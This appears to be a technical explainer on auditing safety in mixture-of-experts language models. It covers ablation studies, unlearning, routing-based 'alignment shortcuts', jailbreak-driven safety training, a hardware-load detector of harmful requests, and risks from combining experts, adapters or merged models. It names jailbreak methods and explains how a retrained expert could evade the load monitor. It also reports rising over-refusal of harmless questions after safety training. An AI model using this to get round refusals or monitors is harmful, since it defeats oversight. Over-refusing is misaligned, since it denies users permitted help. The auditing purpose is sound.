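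Part of the study suggests why routing weights are a poor guide to the damage caused by removing an expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an expert's routing weight correlated well with how far its removal moved the residual stream (0.56 to 0.74, depending on the layer). The size of that movement correlated much less with the effect on the model's output scores (0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others). A router may therefore give high weights to experts that change the residual stream a lot, whether or not later layers make much use of the change.

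### Removing most of a layer's experts

Engmann and colleagues removed experts from six layers of OLMoE, testing 500 token positions in each layer. They removed up to seven of a layer's eight active experts at once, starting with the expert that had the highest routing weight. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, for four of these layers.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
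|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a 35% fall. Engmann and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers are highly redundant, meaning that other parts of the model can compensate for the missing experts. If removing almost any expert does little harm, almost any rule for choosing which experts to prune will look successful.

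Another possible explanation is that these layers add little at most positions. The experiment removed only seven experts, and removing the eighth as well would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the loss stayed near 0.08, the last expert had not been compensating for the others, whereas a jump would mean that it had.

The choice of measure may explain some of the contrast between layers, because it could make the early layers look more redundant than they are. Engmann and colleagues recorded the loss only on the token predicted at the position where they removed the experts. Removing experts in an early layer could also have affected later tokens through attention, and their figures would not include this damage. No attention follows the last layer, so the measurement there captures the whole effect.

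The increase in loss also varied a lot between positions, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed, the median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer, including the last. But at the worst 5% of positions in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by more than 90%. Even in layer 9, the loss at the worst 5% of positions rose by at least 0.71 nats, which cuts that probability by more than half. These positions matter in a safety audit because a single token can turn a reply into a refusal or a leak.

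### Measuring interactions

An expert can matter even if ablating it alone does no harm, because another expert may do the same job. Suppose either of two experts, A and B, can make the shop's system refuse a request for an address. On a set of correct refusals, removing either one alone raises the loss by 0.01 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.40 nats.

The interaction of two experts is the effect of removing both minus the two separate effects:

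I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) = 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.38.

A positive interaction like this one suggests that each expert can compensate when the other is removed. An interaction near zero means that their effects add up. The interaction can also be negative, for example when B only processes what A supplies. Removing either expert alone might then raise the loss by 0.40 nats, and removing both might also raise it by 0.40, which gives an interaction of −0.40.

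Loss is a better measure than accuracy for calculating the interaction between two experts. If a model scores 39% on a four-option exam and ablating either expert reduces it to guessing, at 25%, ablating both can hardly lower the score further. The interaction would look negative only because accuracy had already fallen to chance.

Testing pairs can still miss redundancy among three or more experts. If any one of three experts is enough to produce a refusal, the model will still refuse when one or two of them are ablated, and only ablating all three will reveal that refusals depend on them.

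The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of experts tested together. A layer with 64 experts contains 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. At ten seconds per test, the pairs would take under six hours and the triples nearly five days. Experts in different layers can also compensate for each other. OLMoE's 1,024 experts form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples across all layers, and testing the triples at the same rate would take about 57 years.

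An auditor must therefore choose which combinations to test. Good candidates include an expert and those the router picks when that expert is blocked, experts that write similar vectors on the same tokens, and experts with similar labels. It also helps to remove a large group and, if the behaviour changes, halve the group repeatedly. If removing the whole group changes nothing, that is some evidence that its members are dispensable together, although two of them may have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

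The auditor can also run the reverse test, keeping one expert and removing the rest of the group. In the example, the model can refuse with either A or B alone, so neither is necessary. Calling an expert "responsible" for refusals could therefore mean that the model fails to refuse without it or that the expert can produce refusals alone, and these claims need different tests.

### Effects on later layers

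Removing an expert changes the vector that the next layer's router receives. If two experts there have nearly equal scores, this can switch the selection from one to the other. The measured effect then includes both the missing output and the changed route.

An auditor can separate the effect of losing an expert's output from the effect of later routing changes by recording the original routes and running the ablation twice. The first run makes the later layers use the recorded experts, so it measures the effect of the lost output with later routing held fixed. The second lets the later routers choose freely, so it measures what would happen in the real system. If the second run shows much less damage, the later routers are compensating for the loss. If it shows more, they are probably choosing experts that handle the altered vector badly.

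### Whether it matters which experts run

Removing an expert also reduces computation, so the damage might come from having seven experts instead of eight. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by swapping in alternative expert sets of the same size. For each token in correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, they drew 32 such sets from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They then recalculated the routing weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

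In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of expert set made almost no difference on 79% of tokens. On these, the alternative sets gave the correct token an average probability above 0.9, and the best set beat the router's choice by 0.2 percentage points. On the hardest 7% of tokens, where that average was 0.5 or lower, the best set beat the router's choice by 20.4 points (60.6% against 40.2%). In the first layer, the gap on such tokens was 11.4 points. An auditor who averaged over all tokens would find a gap of about 3 points and miss where the choice of experts matters.

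Yoon and colleagues say that the router is uninformative on these hard tokens, but the best of 33 sets, chosen after seeing the results, will usually beat any particular set. The router's choice ranked first on only 0.8% of the hard tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance, but it was in the top ten on 37%, compared with 30% by chance. The router's choice looks middling, and the results suggest that different experts produce different answers when the model is unsure.

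Ternovtsii and Yurii Bilak tested more directly whether an expert's identity matters by intervening on individual experts in small models with eight layers of 1,024 very simple experts each. They had earlier found that five routing designs gave language models of equal quality, which might suggest that experts are interchangeable.

For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Blocking the router from selecting an expert labelled "temporal" reduced the probability of time-related words by 34% on relevant prompts. Also blocking the 99 most similar experts did not reduce it further, so those experts were not compensating for the loss of the first. Rewriting the output vector of the "geographic" expert cut the probability of geographic words by 46% and had no effect on control prompts.

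Suppression had almost no effect for two of the four experts tested, labelled "cardinal" (for numbers) and "discourse" (for words such as "moreover"), which the router rarely selected on the test prompts. Suppressing a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on each token, so a random one would usually have been idle anyway. A fairer control would suppress another expert that was active on the same prompts.

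They also tried steering the model towards two experts at once. Steering towards the temporal expert alone raised the probability of time-related words by 567%. Adding a geographic expert in the same layer reduced this increase to 41%, but adding a cardinal expert in a different layer reduced it only to 513%. They attribute the interference to the steering method, which shifts the router's scores for every expert in the layer, so the interference is not evidence that the two experts' outputs conflict.

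The interventions give good evidence that some experts have specific effects that neighbouring experts do not have. However, the models had at most 84 million parameters, and the far more complex experts in large models may overlap more.

### When routers shift during unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. It is another way to test what experts cause, because the training can lower the model's score on the unwanted material either by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by sending tokens to different experts.

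Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that standard unlearning methods shift a lot of the routing to different experts. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the overlap between the experts selected before and during unlearning fell steadily. The router sent hazardous tokens to experts that had little to do with the material, so further training damaged those experts and had more difficulty reaching the original ones.

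In one of their experiments, they trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE and left every expert unchanged. The model's score on the hazardous questions fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. This low score was misleading, because the knowledge stored in the experts' weights was still there. The model's score on general questions also fell, from 60% to 30%, so the new routing had harmed performance well beyond the hazardous topics.

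Freezing the routers does not solve the problem, because changes to experts in earlier layers alter the vectors that later routers receive. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using text that the model was supposed to keep handling normally. Across four standard unlearning methods, the average Jaccard overlap between the experts selected before and after unlearning was 0.21 to 0.45, which means each token kept about three to five of its original eight experts. For one of the methods, freezing the routers' weights raised the overlap from 0.43 to only 0.57, or about six of eight experts, and did not improve accuracy on the material to be kept.

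Zhuang and colleagues propose updating only the expert most active on the unwanted material, with a penalty that keeps the router selecting it. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at the same level of forgetting, the general score was 51% after updating one expert, 47% after updating six in the same layer, and 26% after updating six in different layers. They conclude that updating one expert is enough.

More recently, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They found that hazardous text strongly activates several experts. When they updated all the experts with unusually high activity, DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept a general score of 55%, compared with 46% when they tested the single-expert method. Both methods left the hazardous score close to guessing.

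Their explanation is that an expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. If an expert runs on 40% of the unwanted text but only 2% of the ordinary text that the training is meant to protect, the pressure to forget is 20 times as strong as the pressure to preserve, assuming equal weight on both goals and signals of similar size per token. Xie and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to ordinary tokens that reach such experts. Choosing several experts without this correction already gave a general score of 53%, so most of their advantage came from the choice of experts.

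The two studies' results may differ partly because of the training objective. Zhuang and colleagues compared one expert with several using a method that only increases the loss on unwanted text, while Xie and colleagues also penalised damage to ordinary text. A low score on hazardous questions cannot show how many experts hold the knowledge. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original routing, more of the knowledge was recoverable after changing a single expert than after changing all the active experts under a strict limit on router changes.

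An auditor who compares a model before and after any further training should record its routing both times. If both the behaviour and the routing change, the auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the experts lost an ability or stopped receiving the inputs that trigger it.

### Why masking a group does so much more damage

Removing seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at one position usually did little harm, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's exam accuracy collapsed when Wang and colleagues masked a small committee of experts in a single layer. The two experiments used different models and also tested different things.

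The most important difference is probably the number of tokens at which experts are removed. Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one position, so the model could still use those experts' outputs at other positions. Masking an expert on every token removes those outputs too. Outputs at different positions can compensate for each other, as experts A and B can, so removing an expert everywhere can have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing it at single positions.

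Even without such interactions, rare failures add up over a long answer. At the worst 5% of positions in layer 9, removing seven experts at least halved the probability of the correct token. If such positions occurred independently, an answer of 50 tokens would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. A single wrong token can spoil a calculation or the format of an answer while barely changing the average loss.

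The two studies also used different measures. Engmann and colleagues averaged the loss on Wikipedia text, where many words are easy to predict from their neighbours. Wang and colleagues counted correct exam answers, and a damaged model can score lower by failing to answer at all. The committee's experts probably also run on a large share of exam tokens.

The two results are therefore compatible, but neither study included the other's test. To connect them, an auditor could remove one heavily used expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 1%, 10% and then all of the tokens in the same exam questions, measuring both loss and accuracy each time. Repeating this with another expert that is used equally often would also provide the control missing from the masking test.

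## Finding where safety behaviour sits and whether a repair is real

The right audit for an MoE model depends on which parts of it produce refusals of harmful requests. If a few experts produce them, the auditor can concentrate on those experts. If the routers matter most, a change that redirects tokens can remove refusals without changing any expert. If refusals depend on the whole network, the auditor has to test the finished model.

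Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small set of experts could switch refusals on and off, though this doesn't show that those experts do nothing else. However, refusals don't depend only on a few special experts. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that running fewer experts to save time also makes models less safe, even when nobody chose the experts for their link to refusal.

### Mixtral on benign and harmful prompts

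In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) ran ten benign and ten harmful prompts through Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight experts, 256 in all. Siddiky gave each expert two scores for each group of prompts. The frequency score is the expert's share of the routing assignments in its layer. The gradient score measures how much a small change in the router's weights for that expert would change the model's loss.

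Siddiky called an expert shared if its scores for benign and harmful prompts differed by less than a threshold. When scored by frequency, 216 experts were shared, 22 scored higher on benign prompts and 18 scored higher on harmful ones. When scored by gradient, the counts were 245, 6 and 5. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral is distributed and that no small fixed set of experts controls it.

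These counts depend heavily on the thresholds, which Siddiky chose by inspecting the scores. In the first layer, the largest average gradient score was about 0.00005, below the threshold of 0.0001, so every expert in that layer had to be classed as shared. Each group had only ten prompts, so the experts that favoured harmful prompts may also have been responding to the subjects of those prompts.

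In a second experiment, Siddiky suppressed the five experts that most favoured benign prompts and compared the model's replies to 100 harmful prompts with and without the suppression. With experts chosen by the frequency score, refusals fell from 24 to 14, as the model stopped refusing 18 prompts and started refusing 8 others. If suppression had no consistent effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With experts chosen by the gradient score, refusals fell from 34 to 22, as the model stopped refusing 15 prompts and started refusing 3 others. On the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

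The gradient result is probably not noise, but neither test included a control that suppressed five random experts. The unsuppressed model also refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the effect of suppression in the first test. In the gradient test, 19 of the 34 refusals remained after suppression. This could mean that refusal is distributed across many experts, or that it depends on a few and the score identified the wrong five. The study, a university course project, makes distributed refusal plausible but does not establish it.

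### Why the two scores point to different layers

Mixtral's routing was most selective in layers 8 to 15, where the busiest expert received up to 30% of the assignments, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Gradient-based importance scores, however, were highest in the last layers, and the top score in the final layer was about 100 times that in the first.

The frequency scores add up to 1 in every layer, however much or little that layer contributes to the answer.

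The gradient score does depend on that contribution. In the earlier example, experts 1 and 2 run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and output 1 and 5 at one coordinate. If the router's score for expert 2 rises slightly, the layer's value at that coordinate changes at a rate of

g₁g₂[E₂(x) − E₁(x)] = 0.73 × 0.27 × (5 − 1) ≈ 0.79.

If both experts output 5, the rate is zero, no matter how often expert 2 runs. The gradient multiplies this rate by the effect of that coordinate on the loss. The last layer's output goes almost directly into the model's prediction, while later layers can compensate for a change made in the middle of the network. Engmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMoE, where removing experts did the most damage in the last layer.

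Neither score measures refusal. The loss measures how well the model predicts text, so an expert that matters for grammar could have a high gradient.

### How safety training can leave experts uncorrected

Safety training often uses harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, adjusting the model's weights until it refuses such requests. In an MoE model, as with unlearning, this can either correct the experts that helped to write harmful answers or merely route harmful requests to experts that already refuse. Test scores improve either way, but if only the routing changes, a differently worded request may still reach the uncorrected experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this rerouting an alignment shortcut.

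Their own method, RASA, tries to prevent it by training the experts and the routers separately.

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version (a jailbreak) that it answers. Discard any pair that no longer behaves this way.
2. For each expert, subtract how often it runs on the plain requests from how often it runs on the disguised ones. An expert that runs on 20% of the disguised inputs and 5% of the plain ones scores 0.15.
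3. Select the 10–15% of experts with the highest scores. Freeze the routers and every other expert, and train the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests.
4. Freeze the experts and train the routers so that disguised requests follow, on average, the same routes as plain ones.
5. Repeat for three rounds.

Liang and colleagues used three jailbreaks: FlipAttack, which alters the characters of a request; DeepInception, which nests it in a story; and Persuasion, which argues for it. They measured harmlessness, the share of replies that a judge model rated harmless. OLMoE's harmlessness ranged from 0.10 to 0.47 before training on all three jailbreaks and was at least 0.98 afterwards. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose from less than 0.10 to 1.00. Both models also refused more harmless questions that sounded sensitive, with the share refused rising from 0.17 to 0.24 for OLMoE and from 0.05 to 0.24 for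 Qwen3. In longer conversations, an attacker that adapted to OLMoE's replies still succeeded in about half of its attempts, even with a version of RASA designed for conversations.

To test for the shortcut, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while processing each disguised request. They then forced the trained models to use those same experts and measured harmlessness again.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routes | Share of gain lost | RASA | RASA, old routes |
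|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 73% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 51% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training lost between half and three quarters of its gain under the original routes, while RASA lost at most 11%. The test was easier for RASA because its training keeps the routes close to the original ones, but the result still shows that its improvement doesn't rely on new routes.

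The old routes applied only while the model read the request. Routing was unconstrained during the reply, so the table may understate how much ordinary training relied on routing.

The ordinary training in this comparison also badly damaged the model. Judging by the differences Liang and colleagues report, training all of OLMoE's weights on DeepInception produced a model that refused every harmless question in their over-refusal test and scored about zero on MMLU. The experiment is good evidence that the shortcut can occur, but because no developer would release such a model, it doesn't show how much careful safety training relies on the shortcut.

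### Which experts the repair depends on

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were necessary and sufficient for the repair in OLMoE. To test necessity, they reset those experts in the repaired model to their original weights, and harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Resetting the same number of random experts left it at 0.92. To test sufficiency, they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74. That is a gain of 0.64 out of a possible 0.90, and the rest seems to require the retrained routers as well.

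Both tests show that most of the repair is in the experts' weights. The random control is weaker than it looks, because restoring an expert that training never changed has no effect. Across all batches, training changed between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, so if the researchers drew the random experts from the whole model, about three quarters of them would have been unchanged.

Liang and colleagues also trained random experts in place of the selected ones, which is a more informative control. The table shows their results for OLMoE after training on a single jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that the model refused.

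| What the training changed | FlipAttack: harmlessness | FlipAttack: over-refusal | DeepInception: harmlessness | DeepInception: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Routers only | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Selected experts only | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Selected experts and routers (RASA) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Random experts | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
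| Everything | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training random experts taught the model to refuse the jailbreak as well as training the selected ones did, but it also caused far more refusals of harmless questions. Liang and colleagues suggest that training random experts works mainly by changing the routes, but they don't report testing this by restoring the old routes in that model. Training only the routers didn't help, but that training aimed only to match the routes of plain requests, and a different aim might have worked better.

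The location of the selected experts is also uncertain. Between 86% and 96% of the experts that the training changed were in the first four layers. Those layers contain 256 experts, and the training changed at least 79% of them, which is too many to be a small set of safety specialists. When the researchers averaged the scores over all batches before selecting, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly over all 16 layers. Depending on when they averaged the scores, an auditor could report from the same data either that refusal failures start early or that they occur throughout the model.

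The selection may partly reflect the form of the prompts. A request with altered characters differs from a plain one whether or not it is harmful, so some experts may score highly because they process odd spelling. Comparing disguised and plain versions of *harmless* requests would reveal these experts so the auditor could exclude them.

If one set of experts controlled refusal, repairing refusal for one jailbreak should help against the others. In Qwen3, training on Persuasion alone raised harmlessness on that jailbreak to 1.00 but left it at 0.00 for FlipAttack and 0.06 for DeepInception, about where it started. OLMoE showed more transfer in some cases. These results suggest that refusal is distributed across experts. Some experts matter more than others for a given kind of prompt, but training can teach many different groups of experts to refuse, and routing affects which group a request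 reaches.

### Restoring the old routes as an audit check

An auditor can use the restored-routing test on any repair, provided they have the model from before and after it.

1. Choose harmful prompts that the developer did not use in the repair. Measure the rate of harmful answers in the old model and in the repaired one.
2. Run the prompts through the old model and record the selected experts for every token in every layer.
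3. Run them through the repaired model with the recorded experts forced, and measure the rate again. State whether the routing weights come from the old or the new router.
4. Do the same with harmless prompts. If the model now fails at ordinary tasks too, the forced routes have damaged it generally, and the result says little about safety.

The old model's recorded routing choices cover the prompt but not the repaired model's reply, which will contain different words. The auditor can let the routers choose freely during the reply, as Liang and colleagues did. For a stricter test, the auditor can run the old model alongside on the same text and copy its routing choices for each new token.

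Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 40% of the prompts and the repaired model to 5%. With the old routes, the repaired model gives them to 35%. The repair achieved a reduction of 35 percentage points, and 30 of those came from routing:

(35 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 30/35 ≈ 86%.

Only 5 points remain when the auditor restores the original routes. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the 35% is nearly 7 points, so even those 5 points are uncertain unless the auditor compares the answers prompt by prompt.

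"Came from routing" means here that the 30-point reduction disappears without the new routes, not that the new routes would produce it alone. The auditor can measure what they produce alone by forcing them on the old model. If that model's rate of harmful answers falls from 40% to 25%, the new routes alone produce 15 points of the reduction and the new weights alone produce 5. The remaining 15 points require both.

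A repair that works through routing still protects users whose requests follow the new routes, but other prompts or later fine-tuning could send requests back to the uncorrected experts. Liang and colleagues tested this with an attack on OLMoE designed to avoid the experts that RASA had repaired. It succeeded 60% of the time after ordinary training and 12% after RASA. An auditor who finds that most of an improvement came from routing should therefore test many more kinds of prompt before accepting the repair.

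### Estimating risk from hardware load

An outside auditor may not be allowed to read users' requests. In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful requests from the activity of the graphics processors (GPUs) running a model. The GPU starts more threads (small parallel units of work) for an expert that receives more tokens, so thread counts reveal each expert's load without revealing the text.

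RouteScan collects these counts while the model reads the prompt. For each layer, it calculates every expert's share of the load and four measures of how widely the load is spread. It then keeps the measurements that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts most consistently across several datasets. A linear classifier turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1, and RouteScan flags the prompt if the score reaches 0.5.

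Lv and colleagues tested the classifier on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, using two types of GPU. They took harmful prompts from public benchmarks and made a harmless version of each by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing, so that the classifier could not rely on sentence structure alone. In each test, they trained it on some benchmarks and evaluated it on another. The AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one) was between 0.92 and 0.999, and accuracy was between 85% and 98%.

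The study does not report false alarms separately, but they can be estimated from its other figures. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the benchmark HarmBench with one type of GPU, accuracy was 0.8875 and F1 was 0.8989. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, these figures imply a detector that catches every harmful prompt and also flags 22.5% of the harmless ones. On another benchmark, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate below 1%. Ordinary requests may cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately similar prompts, but the study did not measure that.

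RouteScan also reached AUROC values of at least 0.95 on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. But in those tests the harmful prompts were disguised and the harmless ones were not, so the classifier could have been detecting the disguise.

When harmful requests are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 requests.

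| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless requests | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests are harmful, a precision of about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. At a false-alarm rate of 22.5%, precision would be below 0.5% even if the detector caught every harmful request.

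This weakens the privacy argument for the method. If an investigator has to read the flagged requests to find the harmful ones, 999 innocent users lose their privacy for every 90 correct flags. The load data can also reveal some information about the prompts. Lv and colleagues could not reconstruct names, dates or other exact details from the load data, but a classifier could tell to some extent whether a medical prompt concerned cancer (AUROC 0.75).

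RouteScan also assesses requests, not the model's answers, so it flags a harmful request whether the model refuses or complies. It cannot detect a change inside an expert that leaves the load unchanged. If a developer retrains an expert in the last MoE layer so that the model stops refusing, every thread count recorded while the model reads the prompt stays the same, because the prompt's tokens have already been routed in every layer by the time that expert runs. Changes in earlier layers can alter later routes, but the effect may be small. RASA raised OLMoE's harmlessness on DeepInception from 0.10 to 1.00 while barely changing its routing, and a change that lowered harmlessness could be equally hard to detect from the load.

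## Assessing components and models that were built separately

Some systems combine separately trained parts, such as experts from different organisations, adapters, merged models, or whole models behind a router. An auditor can run many of these parts alone, or with only one other part attached, but joining them can still change how each one behaves.

### Experts trained on separate private data

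*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes an MoE language model built from experts that different data owners could train without sharing their data. A newspaper, for example, could contribute an expert trained on its archive and withdraw it later. The procedure has four steps.

1. A developer trains an ordinary dense model on public text. In the study, this model had 7 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens.
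2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second feed-forward network to every layer, starting from the same weights as the public one. The copy is now a small MoE model with two experts per layer.
3. The owner freezes everything that came from the public model, including the attention layers, and trains only the new expert and its part of the router on private data.
4. The developer collects the private experts and places them all beside the public expert in one model.

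The router needs no joint training either. Each expert has its own row of the router's matrix. The row starts as an average of vectors that represent documents from the owner's data, and the owner then tunes it against the public expert's frozen row. The developer stacks the rows to join the experts.

Each private expert therefore learns to compete only with the public one. Suppose the router scores a token 1.0 for the public expert, 1.2 for the maths expert and 1.5 for the code expert. The two owners have separately trained their experts to outscore the public expert on such a token, but nobody has trained the maths and code scores against each other. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting a little from every private expert's score, so that it has to outscore the public expert by a margin.

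The experiment simulated seven data owners, with 50 billion tokens of training for each. The complete model has 37 billion parameters and runs four of its eight experts on each token. The table compares some of its scores with those of the public model and single experts.

| Expert | Test | Public model | Expert alone | All eight combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths problems | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
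| Code | Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Creative writing | Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| News | Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Academic papers | Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Code | MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.9 | 29.5 | 60.4 |

Averaged over all task categories, the combined model scored 52.4 and the public model 42.4. That is a relative gain of 24%, but Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41%. The best rival method, which runs separate models and averages their predictions, scored 47.6.

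An auditor could not have predicted the last column from the one before it. On their own subjects, three specialists scored higher alone than the combined model did, and two scored lower. The code expert scored 29.5 on MMLU, barely above guessing, yet the model that contains a code expert did better than the public model.

The standalone models that were scored also seem to differ slightly from the experts inside FlexOlmo. Shi and colleagues describe the standalone maths expert as a dense model trained on the maths data, whereas the expert inside FlexOlmo is a set of feed-forward networks trained around frozen attention layers. An auditor should test what the owner delivers by attaching the private expert to the public model and running the two together.

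Even if every pair performed well, a larger combination could still perform badly. When Shi and colleagues skipped the coordinated training in a four-expert version, its maths score was 19.3 instead of 51.5, although a maths model trained alone scored 50.4. Coordinated training largely fixed this, but none of the seven pairwise tests runs four experts at once, and each layer of the full model can choose among 70 sets of four.

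### What removing an expert guarantees

The developer withdraws an expert by deleting it and its row of the router. Shi and colleagues claim that this guarantees the complete removal of the owner's data, and the design supports the claim because the private data changed nothing else. The remaining model is the same as if the owner had never taken part. Unlearning in an ordinary MoE model cannot guarantee this, because the data may have influenced every weight.

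An optional extra step weakens the guarantee, though it raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. Each owner selects public documents that resemble its private data, and the developer tunes all the rows of the router on them. After an owner leaves, the other rows still reflect its selection. The trace is probably tiny, but a developer who promises strict removal should skip the step or repeat it without the documents that owner selected.

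The guarantee also assumes that no other owner has the same material. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets not to overlap, but real archives often overlap. If a news article also appears in a collection of forum posts, deleting the news expert doesn't remove the article's influence on the forum expert. A developer also can't recall weights that someone has already downloaded.

Removing data also does not necessarily remove an ability. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But the public model, trained on no documents classified as news, already scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Removing the maths expert would have been a more demanding test, since maths scores rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

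This difference matters for one use that Shi and colleagues suggest, which is to include toxic text when researchers need to detect it and exclude it from public products. Deleting the expert would show that the product no longer contains weights trained on that collection, but not that the product never writes toxic text. None of the study's 31 tasks measures toxic output or tests refusals. With seven removable experts, an operator can also assemble 128 models, each of which needs its own tests before the operator can make a safety claim about it.

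While an expert remains in the model, its weights may reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many documents they could reproduce almost exactly in at least one of ten attempts. The public model reproduced 0.1%, the dense maths model 1.6% and the combined model 0.7%. A deliberately overfitted model reproduced 60%, so the test can detect memorisation. Shi and colleagues expect lower rates for the other datasets, because the maths collection was small and the expert saw it three times. The 0.7% applies to the combined model, but anyone who holds the weights can also run the maths expert with only the public expert. An owner assessing the risk of sharing an expert should test that pair as well. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend a form of training that mathematically limits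 how much a model can reveal about any one document.

### Adapters and merged models

An operator can attach two adapters at once, and their effects can interact, as those of two experts can. Suppose the shop's model gives out an address in 1% of test requests with no adapter, and in 2% with either a legal adapter or a friendly-tone adapter. If the effects added, the rate with both would be 3%. If the auditor measures 10% instead, testing each adapter separately would have missed the extra 7 percentage points.

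Ten adapters form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations. An operator can avoid testing most of them by allowing only combinations on an approved list to run. The auditor then needs the following tests.

| System to test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model without adapters | How it behaved originally | Anything that an adapter changes |
| The model with one adapter | Skills or refusals that this adapter damages | Interactions between adapters |
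| The model with two adapters | Interactions between those two | Interactions that need a third |
| Each approved combination, with the prompts and settings used in the product | How the product behaves on the tested inputs | Which adapter caused a failure |

Only the last test supports a safety claim. The others help the operator find the cause of a failure and avoid repeating every test when one adapter changes.

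Merging combines the weights of several models into a single network, most simply by averaging them. An auditor can test the original models or the merged one, but cannot run an original inside the merged one because the original's weights no longer exist separately there.

A very small network shows why tests of the originals may not carry over. Let it multiply its input x by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. In model A both weights are 1, and in model B both are −1. Both models output x for every possible input:

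A: 1 × 1 × x = x; B: (−1) × (−1) × x = x.

The average of each pair of weights is 0, so the merged model always outputs 0. If this output were the signal that triggers a refusal, both source models would refuse and the merged model would not. The models people merge usually descend from the same base model, which keeps their weights closer together than in this example. Even so, averaging two models' weights does not generally average their behaviours.

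Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues raised the safety problem in 2024 in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. Rejecting unsafe models before merging, a safeguard the title suggests, is not enough to protect the merged model. In experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that models that refuse harmful requests when tested alone can produce a merged model that answers them.

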